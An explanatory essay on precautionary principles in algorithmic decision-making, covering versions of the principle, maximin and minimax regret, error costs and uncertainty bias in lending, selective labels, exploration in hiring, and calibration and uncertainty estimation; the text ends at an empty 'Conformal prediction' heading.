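# Precautionary Principles in Algorithmic Decision-Making

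## What do "precaution" and "algorithmic decision-making" mean?

A precautionary principle calls for guarding against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. People often sum up the idea as "better safe than sorry". Its many versions differ in what triggers the duty to act and in how much they then require. The idea took shape in environmental and public health policy, largely in reaction to regulators who had waited too long. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger got little attention until scientists proved a link to lung disease, when it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

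Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computer procedure to make decisions or help people make them. Banks use such procedures to grant loans, hospitals to read scans, and welfare agencies to select claims for fraud checks. Every such system gets some cases wrong, and an institution that adopts one rarely knows in advance how often it will err or who will suffer from its errors. The question of how to act before the evidence is complete therefore arises both inside the system, each time it handles a case, and for the institution deciding whether to use it.

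### From a score to an action

Most algorithmic decisions start with a score. In *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan define the ideal risk score as the probability of an outcome given the observed facts, written r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x). For a loan, x might be the applicant's income and credit history, and Y = 1 might mean that the applicant defaults. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, such as "refuse if the risk of default is above 10%". The best threshold is one half if refusing someone who would have repaid is as bad as lending to someone who defaults, and it shifts if one mistake is worse than the other. A person or a machine then carries out the decision by granting or refusing the loan.

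The score need not come from machine learning. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A clinic that labels everyone with an index above 30 as at risk of diabetes has built a classifier, though probably not an accurate one.

The standard mathematics assumes that the action does not change the outcome, which is often false in practice. A college may offer extra teaching to a student it predicts will drop out, and the student may then stay. Likewise, a bank that refuses an applicant never finds out whether they would have repaid.

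Governments disagree about how much of this chain a machine must perform before the decision counts as automated. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets a broad test, under which a decision is partly automated if the system gives a score, summary or recommendation to an officer, who then decides. Simple rules count as well as artificial intelligence, but a program that applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, does not. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, chose a narrower test, which covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, "substantially replaces" covers only decisions made without human involvement, so a company can stay outside the rules if trained reviewers actively weigh the output alongside other information. The Canadian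 test is more useful for questions of precaution because an officer who sees a high fraud score may well act on it, and an error in the score can then do harm even though a person made the final decision.

### Weak, strong and super-strong versions

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used ..." to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This is the weak version of the principle. It removes only one excuse for inaction, and only for grave threats and cost-effective measures. It also allows for differences in states' capabilities and leaves open who bears the burden of proof.

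The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists agreed on a statement at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The signatories held that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, society should take precautions "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". They dropped the requirement that the harm be serious and did not mention cost. They also placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and asked for an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

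A super-strong version forbids a risky activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. The environmentalist Brent Blackwelder proposed wording of this kind in 2002. As in the Wingspread group's version, the burden of proof falls on the activity's proponents, but the standard of proof is now close to certainty. Critics sometimes attack all precaution as if it demanded this, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as a misconception. Reversing the burden is usually taken to mean that proponents must show safety up to some threshold, and the debate is about where to set it.

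Suppose a welfare agency is considering a tool that flags claims for fraud, and there is some reason to fear, but no proof, that it will cut off families entitled to help. Under the weak version, the agency cannot use the lack of proof as a reason to skip affordable safeguards, such as a quick appeal. Under the strong version, the vendor must show that the tool is acceptably safe. Under the super-strong version, the agency cannot use the tool until the evidence rules out the harm. Hardly any statistical tool could meet that condition, since all of them make some errors.

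Most versions of the precautionary principle fit a general form given by the economist Alan Randall: if the evidence for a threat is stronger than E, and the threat is more serious than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. Debates about the principle are often about where to set E, T and R.

### Choosing actions, judging evidence, shaping procedure

Versions also differ in purpose. Some are rules for choosing an action. Under the bioethicist David Resnik's version, for example, decision-makers should take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. Resnik calls a threat plausible when scientific arguments support it, whether or not it is likely.

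Other versions of the precautionary principle set standards of evidence. A regulator can err by restricting a safe system or by allowing a harmful one. Scientists guard mainly against claiming an effect that does not exist, because false claims accumulate in the body of knowledge. If regulators do the same, they will miss some harms. Several philosophers therefore argue that regulators should accept more needless restrictions to reduce the number of missed harms. Toxicologists already apply this kind of caution when they divide the exposure found acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to estimate an acceptable dose for humans.

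John Harris and Søren Holm object that systematically discounting evidence that points one way distorts people's beliefs. Defenders of precaution reply that people can treat a safety margin as an assumption and act on it, without believing it, until better information is available. This reply is sound as long as someone collects that information.

Procedural versions specify who takes part in a decision, which alternatives they examine and who has to prove what, but leave the choice of action open. The burden of proof also affects how much people learn about risks. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has pointed out that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for problems. Requiring the maker to demonstrate safety gives it a reason to run tests. The same incentives apply to a company that sells a hiring or lending algorithm.

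A precautionary principle can play several roles at once. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, treats precaution as "a procedural requirement, a decision rule, and an epistemic rule". The Wingspread statement is an example, since it calls for measures, relaxes the evidence needed to justify them and moves the burden of proof.

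### Kinds of not knowing

Decision theorists give "risk", "uncertainty" and "ignorance" narrower meanings than everyday speech does. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can put a probability on each. Under uncertainty, the possible outcomes are known, but their probabilities are missing, partial or imprecise. Under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete. A bank that has lent to the same sort of customer for twenty years is close to deciding under risk. An agency that buys a fraud detector developed in another country faces uncertainty, because it knows the tool may work badly but has little basis for estimating how likely that is. An agency that lets a software agent send messages and move money on its own is nearer to ignorance, because the software may go wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

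Many writers reserve the term "precaution" for cases of uncertainty and ignorance, where probabilities are unavailable. Dominic Roser disputes the importance of distinguishing these cases from those with known probabilities. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises Roser's argument that policymakers almost always have some probabilities, however shaky, and should use the best they have. Roser also holds that people should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities. If that is right, an agency cannot dismiss the case for caution merely by producing a probability estimate.

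Machine learning researchers also divide uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation between cases, and epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can settle only the second. The difference matters much more when a system can wait, refuse or ask for more information than when it must answer at once, because waiting helps only if there is something to find out.

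The division depends on what the system measures. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two groups of cases that overlap when the learner uses one feature but separate cleanly when it uses two, so the apparent randomness disappears. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point about the coin, since someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) extends the point to practical modelling, where a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise. Which defaults a lender calls "random" therefore depends on its model as well as its customers.

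More data can fail to remove epistemic uncertainty, despite the common shorthand that it does. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves this with a construction in which a hidden fair coin toss determines the outcome in one region. The system must predict a case from that region, but all its training cases come from another region, where outcomes are unrelated to the coin. A million more of these training cases would leave its uncertainty unchanged, while a single case from the region it must predict would remove all doubt. In a noisier variant where one case in ten thousand comes from that region, a data set much smaller than ten thousand cases provides almost no information about it.

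For example, a bank's repayment records cover only the people it approved, so collecting more records of the same kind may teach it little about the people it turned away. To find out whether they would repay, the bank would have to lend to some of them. In such a case, "wait for more data" is poor advice unless someone also changes where the data comes from.

### Precaution within the system and about the system

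Precaution within the system is caution written into how an algorithm estimates, decides or acts. A simple example is a classifier with a reject option, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman trace to work from 1970. A loan system with this option might approve applicants with low estimated risk, refuse those with high risk, and send the rest to a loan officer.

Precaution about the system means that people or institutions are cautious about whether and how to use it. Canada's federal directive, for example, requires a senior official to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before a department puts an automated decision system into production (Government of Canada, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, 2024). Production includes a small pilot if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, but not a laboratory test on sample data.

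Neither kind can replace the other. A reject option helps with cases that the designers expected to be difficult, but an agency cannot use it to decide whether the tool's purpose is acceptable. An impact assessment happens before most cases arrive, so a person or system still has to handle the unusual ones.

### Deploy, pilot or reject

Two decision rules often serve as formal versions of precaution. Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. The two rules can lead to different choices, and either can lead to a different choice than maximizing expected value.

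An agency can deploy a new tool, pilot it or reject it. The tool will turn out to be either harmless or harmful, and the agency rates the results on a common scale.

| Option | If harmless | If harmful | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | −100 | −100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 2 | −8 | −8 | 8 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

An agency that follows maximin compares the worst outcomes and rejects the tool, because 0 is better than −8 or −100. An agency that follows minimax regret calculates each option's regret, which is how far it falls short of the best available result, and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the tool is harmless, the best result is 10, so piloting has a regret of 8 and rejecting has a regret of 10. If the tool is harmful, the best result is 0, so piloting has a regret of 8 and deploying has a regret of 100. The largest regret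 is 8 for piloting, 10 for rejecting and 100 for deploying, so the agency runs the pilot.

Calculating expected value also requires a probability. Let p be the chance that the tool is harmful. Deploying is then worth 10 − 110p on average, piloting 2 − 10p, and rejecting 0. Deploying is best when p is below 8%, piloting when p is between 8% and 20%, and rejecting when p is above 20%. The agency does not need an exact figure. If its experts agree only that p is between 10% and 15%, piloting is best throughout that range. If they can say only that p is between 5% and 30%, each of the three options is best somewhere in the range, and expected value alone does not determine which to choose.

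Maximin considers only the worst cases, so an agency using it would still reject the tool if the benefit of a harmless deployment rose from 10 to 10,000. Minimax regret also counts the benefit lost by rejecting a harmless tool, and an agency using it deploys once that lost benefit exceeds 102, however likely the harm is. Maximin needs only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst, but minimax regret subtracts one outcome's value from another's, so the sizes of the differences must also be meaningful.

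Because maximin can be extreme, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits it to cases that meet four conditions. Probabilities must be unavailable or very unreliable, the decision-maker must care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the options that maximin rules out must have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats must be realistic. The agency's choice may fail the third condition, because although a loss of 100 from deployment could well be unacceptable, many agencies would tolerate the pilot's possible loss of 8. Martin Peterson's proposal fits the example better. It rules out any option with a non-zero chance of an outcome below a fixed floor. A floor of −50 rules out deployment, but the agency still has to choose between piloting and rejecting.

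Scholars disagree about whether minimax regret or maximin is the precautionary rule. Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail, but would do some harm to animals that drink there. Minimax regret favours treating the lake, because the greatest regret would come from withholding a cure that would have worked. Maximin favours leaving it alone, because the worst outcome is a dead lake with contaminated water. Hansson considers this the precautionary choice because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes into account the benefits lost through caution.

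The table also omits the value of what the agency learns from the pilot and includes only the immediate results, although Randall holds that a good precautionary remedy should produce evidence as well as protection. If the pilot reaches people missing from the older records, it may supply data that further waiting would not have provided.

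## Which mistakes should a cautious algorithm avoid?

"Err on the side of caution" is clear advice when one possible error is far worse than the other. In *Speculations on Uncertainty and Humane Algorithms*, Gray (2024) imagines an algorithm that predicts suicide attempts. Many false alarms would be annoying, but a single missed case could be catastrophic, so the cautious choice is to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases.

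In lending, it is less clear which mistakes a cautious algorithm should avoid. A bank makes a wrongful approval when it lends to someone who then defaults, and a wrongful denial when it refuses someone who would have repaid. A stricter bank makes fewer wrongful approvals but more wrongful denials, so it protects its own money at the expense of creditworthy applicants. Whether that counts as caution depends on whose losses matter. The technical terms are also inconsistent. *Humble AI* (Knowles, D'Cruz et al., 2023) calls an approved borrower who defaults a "false positive", while *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen et al., 2025) calls the same borrower a "false negative". An instruction to avoid false positives could therefore make one lender stricter and another more lenient.

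Too many false alarms can cause the accident they are meant to prevent. In 2015 two cars collided on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, and two people needed leg amputations. As Gray recounts, the designers had made the safety system err on the side of caution because its sensors could not always detect what was happening on the track. The system stopped the ride needlessly so often that the operators came to distrust it, and they overrode it when the danger was real.

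### Setting a threshold by cost

A lender can choose a threshold by putting a value on each outcome. Suppose that a repaid loan brings a gain of G, a default brings a loss of L, and a refusal brings nothing. If p is the chance of repayment, lending is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than zero when

p > L / (L + G).

If a default costs a bank nine times what a repaid loan earns, the bank should lend to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%.

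The answer depends on whose gains and losses the bank counts. The figures above include only the bank's own. If the loan is also worth 2 to a borrower who repays it, the total gain is 3 and the threshold falls to 9/12, or 0.75. But default also hurts borrowers, leaving them with a debt and a damaged credit record, so considering their interests does not always favor more lending. If that harm comes to 9, the total loss is 18 and the threshold rises to 18/21, or about 0.86.

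### Two applicants with the same estimate

The formula uses a single probability, but a bank may be much surer of its estimate for one person than for another. Suppose Anna has borrowed from the bank for years and Ben has recently arrived from abroad. The bank's model estimates a 0.93 chance of repayment for both, with a narrow range of plausible values for Anna and a wide one for Ben. If the bank loses 9 on a default and gains 1 on a repaid loan, the expected value of lending is 10p − 9, where p is the chance of repayment.

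| Applicant | Estimate | Interval | Value at the estimate | Value at the low end | Value at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.93 | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.93 | 0.80 to 0.98 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

A bank that goes by expected value lends to both, since each loan is worth 0.30 on average. A bank that wants to be safe might apply maximin to the interval by comparing its low end with the threshold of 0.9. It would approve Anna, whose low end is 0.91, and refuse Ben, whose low end is 0.80. Minimax regret also narrowly favors refusing Ben, because lending could turn out 1.00 worse than refusing, while refusing could turn out 0.80 worse than lending.

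The low-end rule adds more caution to a threshold that already reflects the high cost of default. On expected value, refusing an applicant with an estimated 0.93 chance of repaying makes sense only if a default costs more than 13 times the gain from a repaid loan, and the bank had put that ratio at 9.

There is still a respectable argument for the rule. Suppose 1,000 people like Ben apply. If the model's errors about them are independent, they will roughly cancel out and the bank will earn about 300. But all 1,000 estimates may depend on the same limited data. If the true repayment rate for the whole group is 0.80, the bank loses about 1,000. Such errors do not average out, so a lender has good reason to fear them. But instead of refusing everyone in the group, the bank could make 20 loans first, at an expected loss of about 20 if the low figure is right, and use the results to narrow the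 interval.

### Uncertainty bias

Refusals like Ben's can fall on a whole group. In *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, Goodman and Flaxman (2016) call this "uncertainty bias". It arises when a group is under-represented in the data, which makes predictions about it less certain, and the algorithm favors more certain predictions.

Goodman and Flaxman simulated data sets of 500 people in which everyone had a 95% chance of repaying, whatever their race. The lending rule approved an applicant if the low end of the 95% confidence interval was above 90%. White applicants always got loans, but non-white applicants got none when they made up less than 30% of the population. If a default loses the lender 9 and a repaid loan gains it 1, each of those refusals cost the lender 0.50 on average, so the rule hurt both the lender and the applicants it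 refused. The simulation demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it includes only two groups. Real scoring systems combine many characteristics, and Goodman and Flaxman expect people with rare combinations to be disadvantaged in the same way.

Gray attributes the problem to confusing aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The bank can price the ordinary variation between borrowers, but it does not know how often people like Ben default. The low-end rule reduces both kinds of uncertainty to one number, so a refusal for lack of information looks the same as a refusal for bad prospects. Gray thinks the system decides badly because it has no output for "I don't know". If it reported intervals, a user could see that an estimate with a range of 29% to 33% is stable and one with a range of 5% to 95% is nearly worthless.

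That diagnosis seems right but incomplete. A loan officer who knew that Ben's problem was missing information could ask for foreign bank statements. But unless the system can refer the case elsewhere, somebody must still decide, and admitting uncertainty does not settle what to do with Ben in the meantime.

Dropping the low-end rule would not remove the disadvantage either. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) studied credit records for 50 million Americans and found that a widely used credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. When a score is noisy, a sensible lender gives it less weight and moves its estimate of the applicant's risk towards the group's average. A good borrower from a group with noisy scores has trouble standing out, even if the lender simply maximizes expected value.

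The cause was mostly in the data, since many of these applicants had short or sparse credit histories. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. In Blattner and Nelson's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half.

### The case for "humble" AI

Knowles and colleagues object to the habit of setting strict thresholds to avoid wrongful approvals. They accept that strictness can be the best policy when wrongful approvals do much more harm than wrongful refusals. But they argue that institutions see the losses from defaults and seldom see what is lost when they turn away someone who would have repaid. People also tend to take a refusal as a judgement on their character. Those who feel wrongly distrusted may come to resent the system or stop trying to meet its standards.

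Part of their case is that in the tail of the distribution, where a very strict threshold lies, weak correlations have too much influence and irrelevant features can decide the outcome. They offer no experiment to support this, and small differences decide borderline cases at any threshold. The problem would be worse at a strict threshold if the training data had few cases near it, and a lender can check whether it does.

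Their argument about feedback is stronger. A refused applicant has no chance to prove the bank wrong, and the bank may even take a large number of refusals as a sign that its model works. One refusal can also lead to another. Someone turned down for a flat in a prosperous area may rent in a poorer one, and the new postcode may count against them in their next application.

### Learning only about the people approved

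Researchers call the gap in the bank's records the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome, such as repayment, and it exists only for people who received a particular decision, such as loan approval. The same gap affects bail, where a judge never learns whether a detained person would have returned to court. The gap makes new systems difficult to evaluate as well as train, because the data used to judge them come from the decision process they are supposed to improve (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

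*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured sampling bias in credit scoring using a sample of loans approved at random, which lenders rarely collect. Tests that used only previously approved customers made scoring models look better than they were, because an earlier model had rated those customers safest and the hard cases were missing.

Statistical corrections have limits. One method gives extra weight to approved borrowers who resemble refused applicants, but it cannot work for a kind of applicant the bank has never approved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* notes that standard corrections often fail in this situation even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. They are even less reliable when the decision-maker knew more. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant with a good score because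 of a court judgment for debt that the model's data omit. Approved borrowers with similar data would then be a poor guide to how that applicant would have behaved.

Kozodoi and colleagues also tried guessing the missing outcomes and adding them to the training data, but this brought only modest gains. It helped more to correct the evaluation by combining the known outcomes with prior estimates of how many refused applicants would have defaulted. Using that method to decide how many people to approve raised profit by about 8%.

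### Scepticism, curiosity and commitment

Knowles and colleagues propose scepticism, curiosity and commitment as remedies. Scepticism means assuming that the model lacks relevant information, and continuing to look for more about a person while the prediction remains uncertain. Curiosity means sometimes approving people below the threshold to find out how they behave. Commitment means accepting some loss of efficiency to avoid wronging trustworthy people, for instance by having a review board weigh wrongful denials alongside wrongful approvals, or by sending doubtful cases to a human.

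Knowles later helped apply these ideas to hiring. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, worked with a commercial platform that scores candidates and shows recruiters the top of the list. They hid random parts of each candidate's profile, recalculated the score many times and recorded how the scores varied. They sampled repeatedly from those scores to estimate how likely each candidate was to take each place in the ranking. They then sorted candidates by average rank and separately listed those whose rank was most uncertain.

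With pools of 1,000 candidates and shortlists of 50, most candidates were indistinguishable. The original and revised shortlists often had little in common. The published overlap scores imply that the two lists shared 41 of 50 names for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, 12 for a software developer and none for a business development manager. This is good evidence that the exact order on such a list means little, but weaker evidence that the revised list is better, since nobody knows how the rejected candidates would have performed. In simulations, where the researchers knew the true order, the revised method recovered it more accurately.

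The researchers also showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policymakers. One participant warned that a separate list of "uncertain" candidates could make the model's uncertainty look like a fault in the candidates.

There is better evidence for approving some applicants in order to learn from the results. Wei's *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) analyses a simplified case in which applicants have no distinguishing features. For a decision-maker who cares about the average result over an unlimited future, the best policy always keeps some chance of approval, however poor the results so far. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) similarly argues that some randomness in approvals is often necessary, and that a system should learn which decisions to make, taking into account what each will reveal, before it relies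 on predictions from past approvals.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested an exploring algorithm on data from a Fortune 500 company that was choosing whom to interview for professional jobs. A standard algorithm picked the candidates with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The exploring algorithm used the high end of each candidate's interval, so between two people with equal predictions it chose the one whose prediction was less certain. That rule would put Ben ahead of Anna. The rationale is that an interviewer will soon discover an overestimate, but nobody will discover an underestimate if the candidate never gets an interview.

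| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Estimated share of those selected who are hired |
|---|---|---|
| Company recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

The exploring algorithm did better than the recruiters on both measures, but exploration lowered its hiring rate by five percentage points compared with the standard algorithm. The hiring rates are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred those outcomes from similar candidates whom it did interview. They think the inference is reasonable because recruiters had seen little beyond the same résumés. Two other methods of comparison also favoured the algorithms over the recruiters.

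Competition between employers might provide some of this exploration without any change to the algorithms. If one employer wrongly rejects a candidate, another may hire them and create the missing record. This safeguard is weaker when employers buy their algorithms from the same vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined 4 million job applications screened by one vendor's algorithms. Among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than would be expected by chance.

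### Who pays for trusting more people?

An unsuccessful interview takes a few hours of an employer's time, though it may take a slot from another candidate. An unsuccessful loan does much more harm. At a repayment chance of 0.80, a bank with the costs used above would lose about 100 on every 100 loans. It would need more than 330 loans as good as Anna's to make up that loss. The bank might accept lower profits or charge other borrowers more. Some of the new borrowers would default and end up worse off than if the bank had refused them.

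Experimenting with decisions to learn from the results is hardest to justify when the harm falls on somebody who gets nothing from the decision. If a court releases a defendant it would normally detain, the victim of any later crime will probably be a stranger to both. A child protection agency that left children with parents it considered dangerous, in order to test its predictions, would be experimenting on the children. Knowles and colleagues include bail and child custody among their examples, and say that humility does not mean trusting everyone. But an argument that works for interviews, and for small loans made in limited numbers, does not carry over to those cases, where gathering more information before the decision is much safer than learning from the result.

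### Who should choose the threshold?

Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because they must decide when the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly want more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Setting a lending threshold at a 0.9 probability of repayment is also a value judgement, since it implies that one default is as bad as nine missed good loans.

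Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists could leave such judgements to others by reporting only probabilities. Many software developers take a similar view, supplying the score and letting the customer pick the threshold. Heather Douglas showed why this separation is hard to maintain. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists had to classify ambiguous tissue samples, and their choices affected the final probabilities. Developers make comparable choices when they decide how late a payment must be to count as a default. The 95% confidence level in Goodman and Flaxman's lending rule was also a choice. A lower level would have produced narrower intervals and let more non-white applicants qualify.

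Developers are nevertheless poorly placed to set the threshold itself, since they may sell one product to many customers for whom errors have different consequences. The institution that uses the system knows how errors affect it, but it is mostly affected by one kind. A bank's accounts, for example, show defaults but not wrongful denials. Knowing that wrongful denials happen may not be enough to change this. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, Britain and Germany, in which 88% agreed that qualified candidates get screened out because their résumés do not exactly match the job description.

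The people judged know most about the harm a wrongful denial does, and they have the best claim to be heard about it. But they are not neutral, since applicants may give little thought to the other borrowers or strangers whom leniency would harm. Asking people which error rates they prefer would not be enough either. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), participants priced warning signals of varying quality as if they did not distinguish false alarms from missed warnings, even when one cost them more than the other.

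It would be better for the developer to publish how many errors of each kind to expect at several thresholds, and to state clearly what nobody knows about refused applicants. The institution can then propose a threshold and explain how serious it considers each kind of error, and people who represent applicants and affected third parties can challenge that judgement before the system goes into use. For a court or a welfare agency, which exercises public power over people who cannot go elsewhere, the representatives' agreement should count heavily. A private lender has a stronger claim to decide what risks to take with its own money, but it should still have to show that it has taken into account the people it turns away.

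## How can an algorithm estimate that it may be wrong?

A lending threshold of 0.9 works as intended only if about nine in ten applicants with a score of 0.9 repay their loans. If only eight in ten do, the bank loses money on loans it considered safe, even if it carefully weighed the cost of each kind of error. A cautious algorithm therefore needs a reliable estimate of its chance of being wrong.

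### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence level. To measure it, a tester groups predictions by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were correct. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, measured the calibration of AI agents that searched a folder of synthetic financial documents for answers and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The table shows the results for Anthropic's model Fable 5 when the folder also held irrelevant documents.

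| Stated confidence | Number of answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–59 | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% | 25.8 |
| 60–79 | 5 | 72.0% | 100% | 28.0 |
| 80–89 | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% | 20.0 |
| 90–100 | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% | 4.6 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. Here it is (6 × 25.8 + 5 × 28.0 + 26 × 20.0 + 81 × 4.6) / 118, or about 10 points. The figure depends on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups, and five answers are too few to measure a gap reliably. ECE also counts underconfidence, as in the second row, the same as overconfidence.

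A confidence score can have a perfect expected calibration error (ECE) and still be useless. If 90% of a bank's applicants repay and its model gives them all a 0.9 chance of repaying, the ECE is zero, but the scores don't help the bank tell which applicants will repay. Testers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right predictions from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

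The Brier score, which reflects both qualities, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% confidence scores 0.36. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

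Developers can often correct a system that is consistently overconfident by fitting a curve that maps its scores to the frequencies they observe. The curve changes the scores but not the order of the cases, so it cannot help a system that mixes up safe and risky cases.

Good calibration overall can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose a model predicts a 93% chance of repayment for 900 applicants like Anna, who repay 94.4% of the time, and for 100 like Ben, who repay 80% of the time. About 930 of the 1,000 repay, so the model looks well calibrated, but its prediction is 13 percentage points too high for applicants like Ben.

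### Disagreement between models

A calibration test describes groups of past cases, but developers can judge how uncertain a prediction about one new case is by comparing the predictions of several models. A Bayesian method starts with many possible models and a weight for each, raises the weights of those that fit the training data well, and averages all the models' predictions according to their weights. If the models with substantial weight still disagree about a case, the training data are not enough to determine the answer.

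The exact calculation requires too much computation for large neural networks, so developers often use an ensemble. They train the same kind of network several times, with different random starting points or different samples of the data, and check how much the predictions differ.

Suppose five models all give Anna a 0.93 chance of repaying. For Ben they give 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.93 and 0.78, which also average 0.93. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) sets out the usual way to express the difference. It uses entropy, which runs from 0 bits for a certain prediction to 1 bit for an even chance:

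- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the entropies of the separate predictions.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

The total uncertainty is 0.37 bits for both applicants. For Anna, all of it is aleatoric, because the models agree. For Ben, the aleatoric part is 0.31 bits, which leaves 0.06 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

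Disagreement between models is a good reason to doubt a prediction, but agreement is a weaker reason to trust it, because models trained on the same records have the same gaps. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, illustrate this with a model too simple for its data, which predicts badly but shows little uncertainty. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a further problem, "epistemic collapse", in which the estimate of epistemic uncertainty shrinks towards zero as a network grows.

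### Intervals and unfamiliar cases

A single probability can look more exact than the evidence allows. Gray gives the example of BASH-GN, a tool that predicts the risk of sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. For one set of patient details, it returns "30.9% - low risk". A doctor cannot tell from this whether the plausible range is narrow or runs from 5% to 95%. This matters because, as Gray notes, medical models fitted to different samples of the same population have given significantly different results.

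To calculate an interval probability, the analyst keeps every model that is compatible with the evidence and reports the lowest and highest probabilities they give. For Ben, the five models above would produce an interval of 0.78 to 0.99.

The method's weakness is that the interval depends on which models the analyst chooses. One extreme model can make the interval too wide to be useful, but if the analyst discards extreme models, the interval may miss the true value. An interval also does not help a user who misunderstands what the probability refers to. Gray points out that a 31% risk of sleep apnoea could mean 31% of similar patients, 31% of the patient's nights or 31% of the time asleep.

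Other methods measure how far a new case lies from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained 17 methods on white wines and tested whether higher epistemic uncertainty picked out red wines. Most methods did well, and a simple distance measure reached an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the best method, an ensemble, fell to 0.67. Two methods that had given the best estimates of epistemic uncertainty elsewhere in the study scored 0.53 and 0.55, barely better than chance.

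The red wines were still distinguishable from the white wines, because a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours reached 0.95. The two differed in their combinations of features, which the distance measure missed. A hospital that tests its system on blurred scans therefore cannot assume it will also flag a scan of a rare disease.

### Conformal prediction

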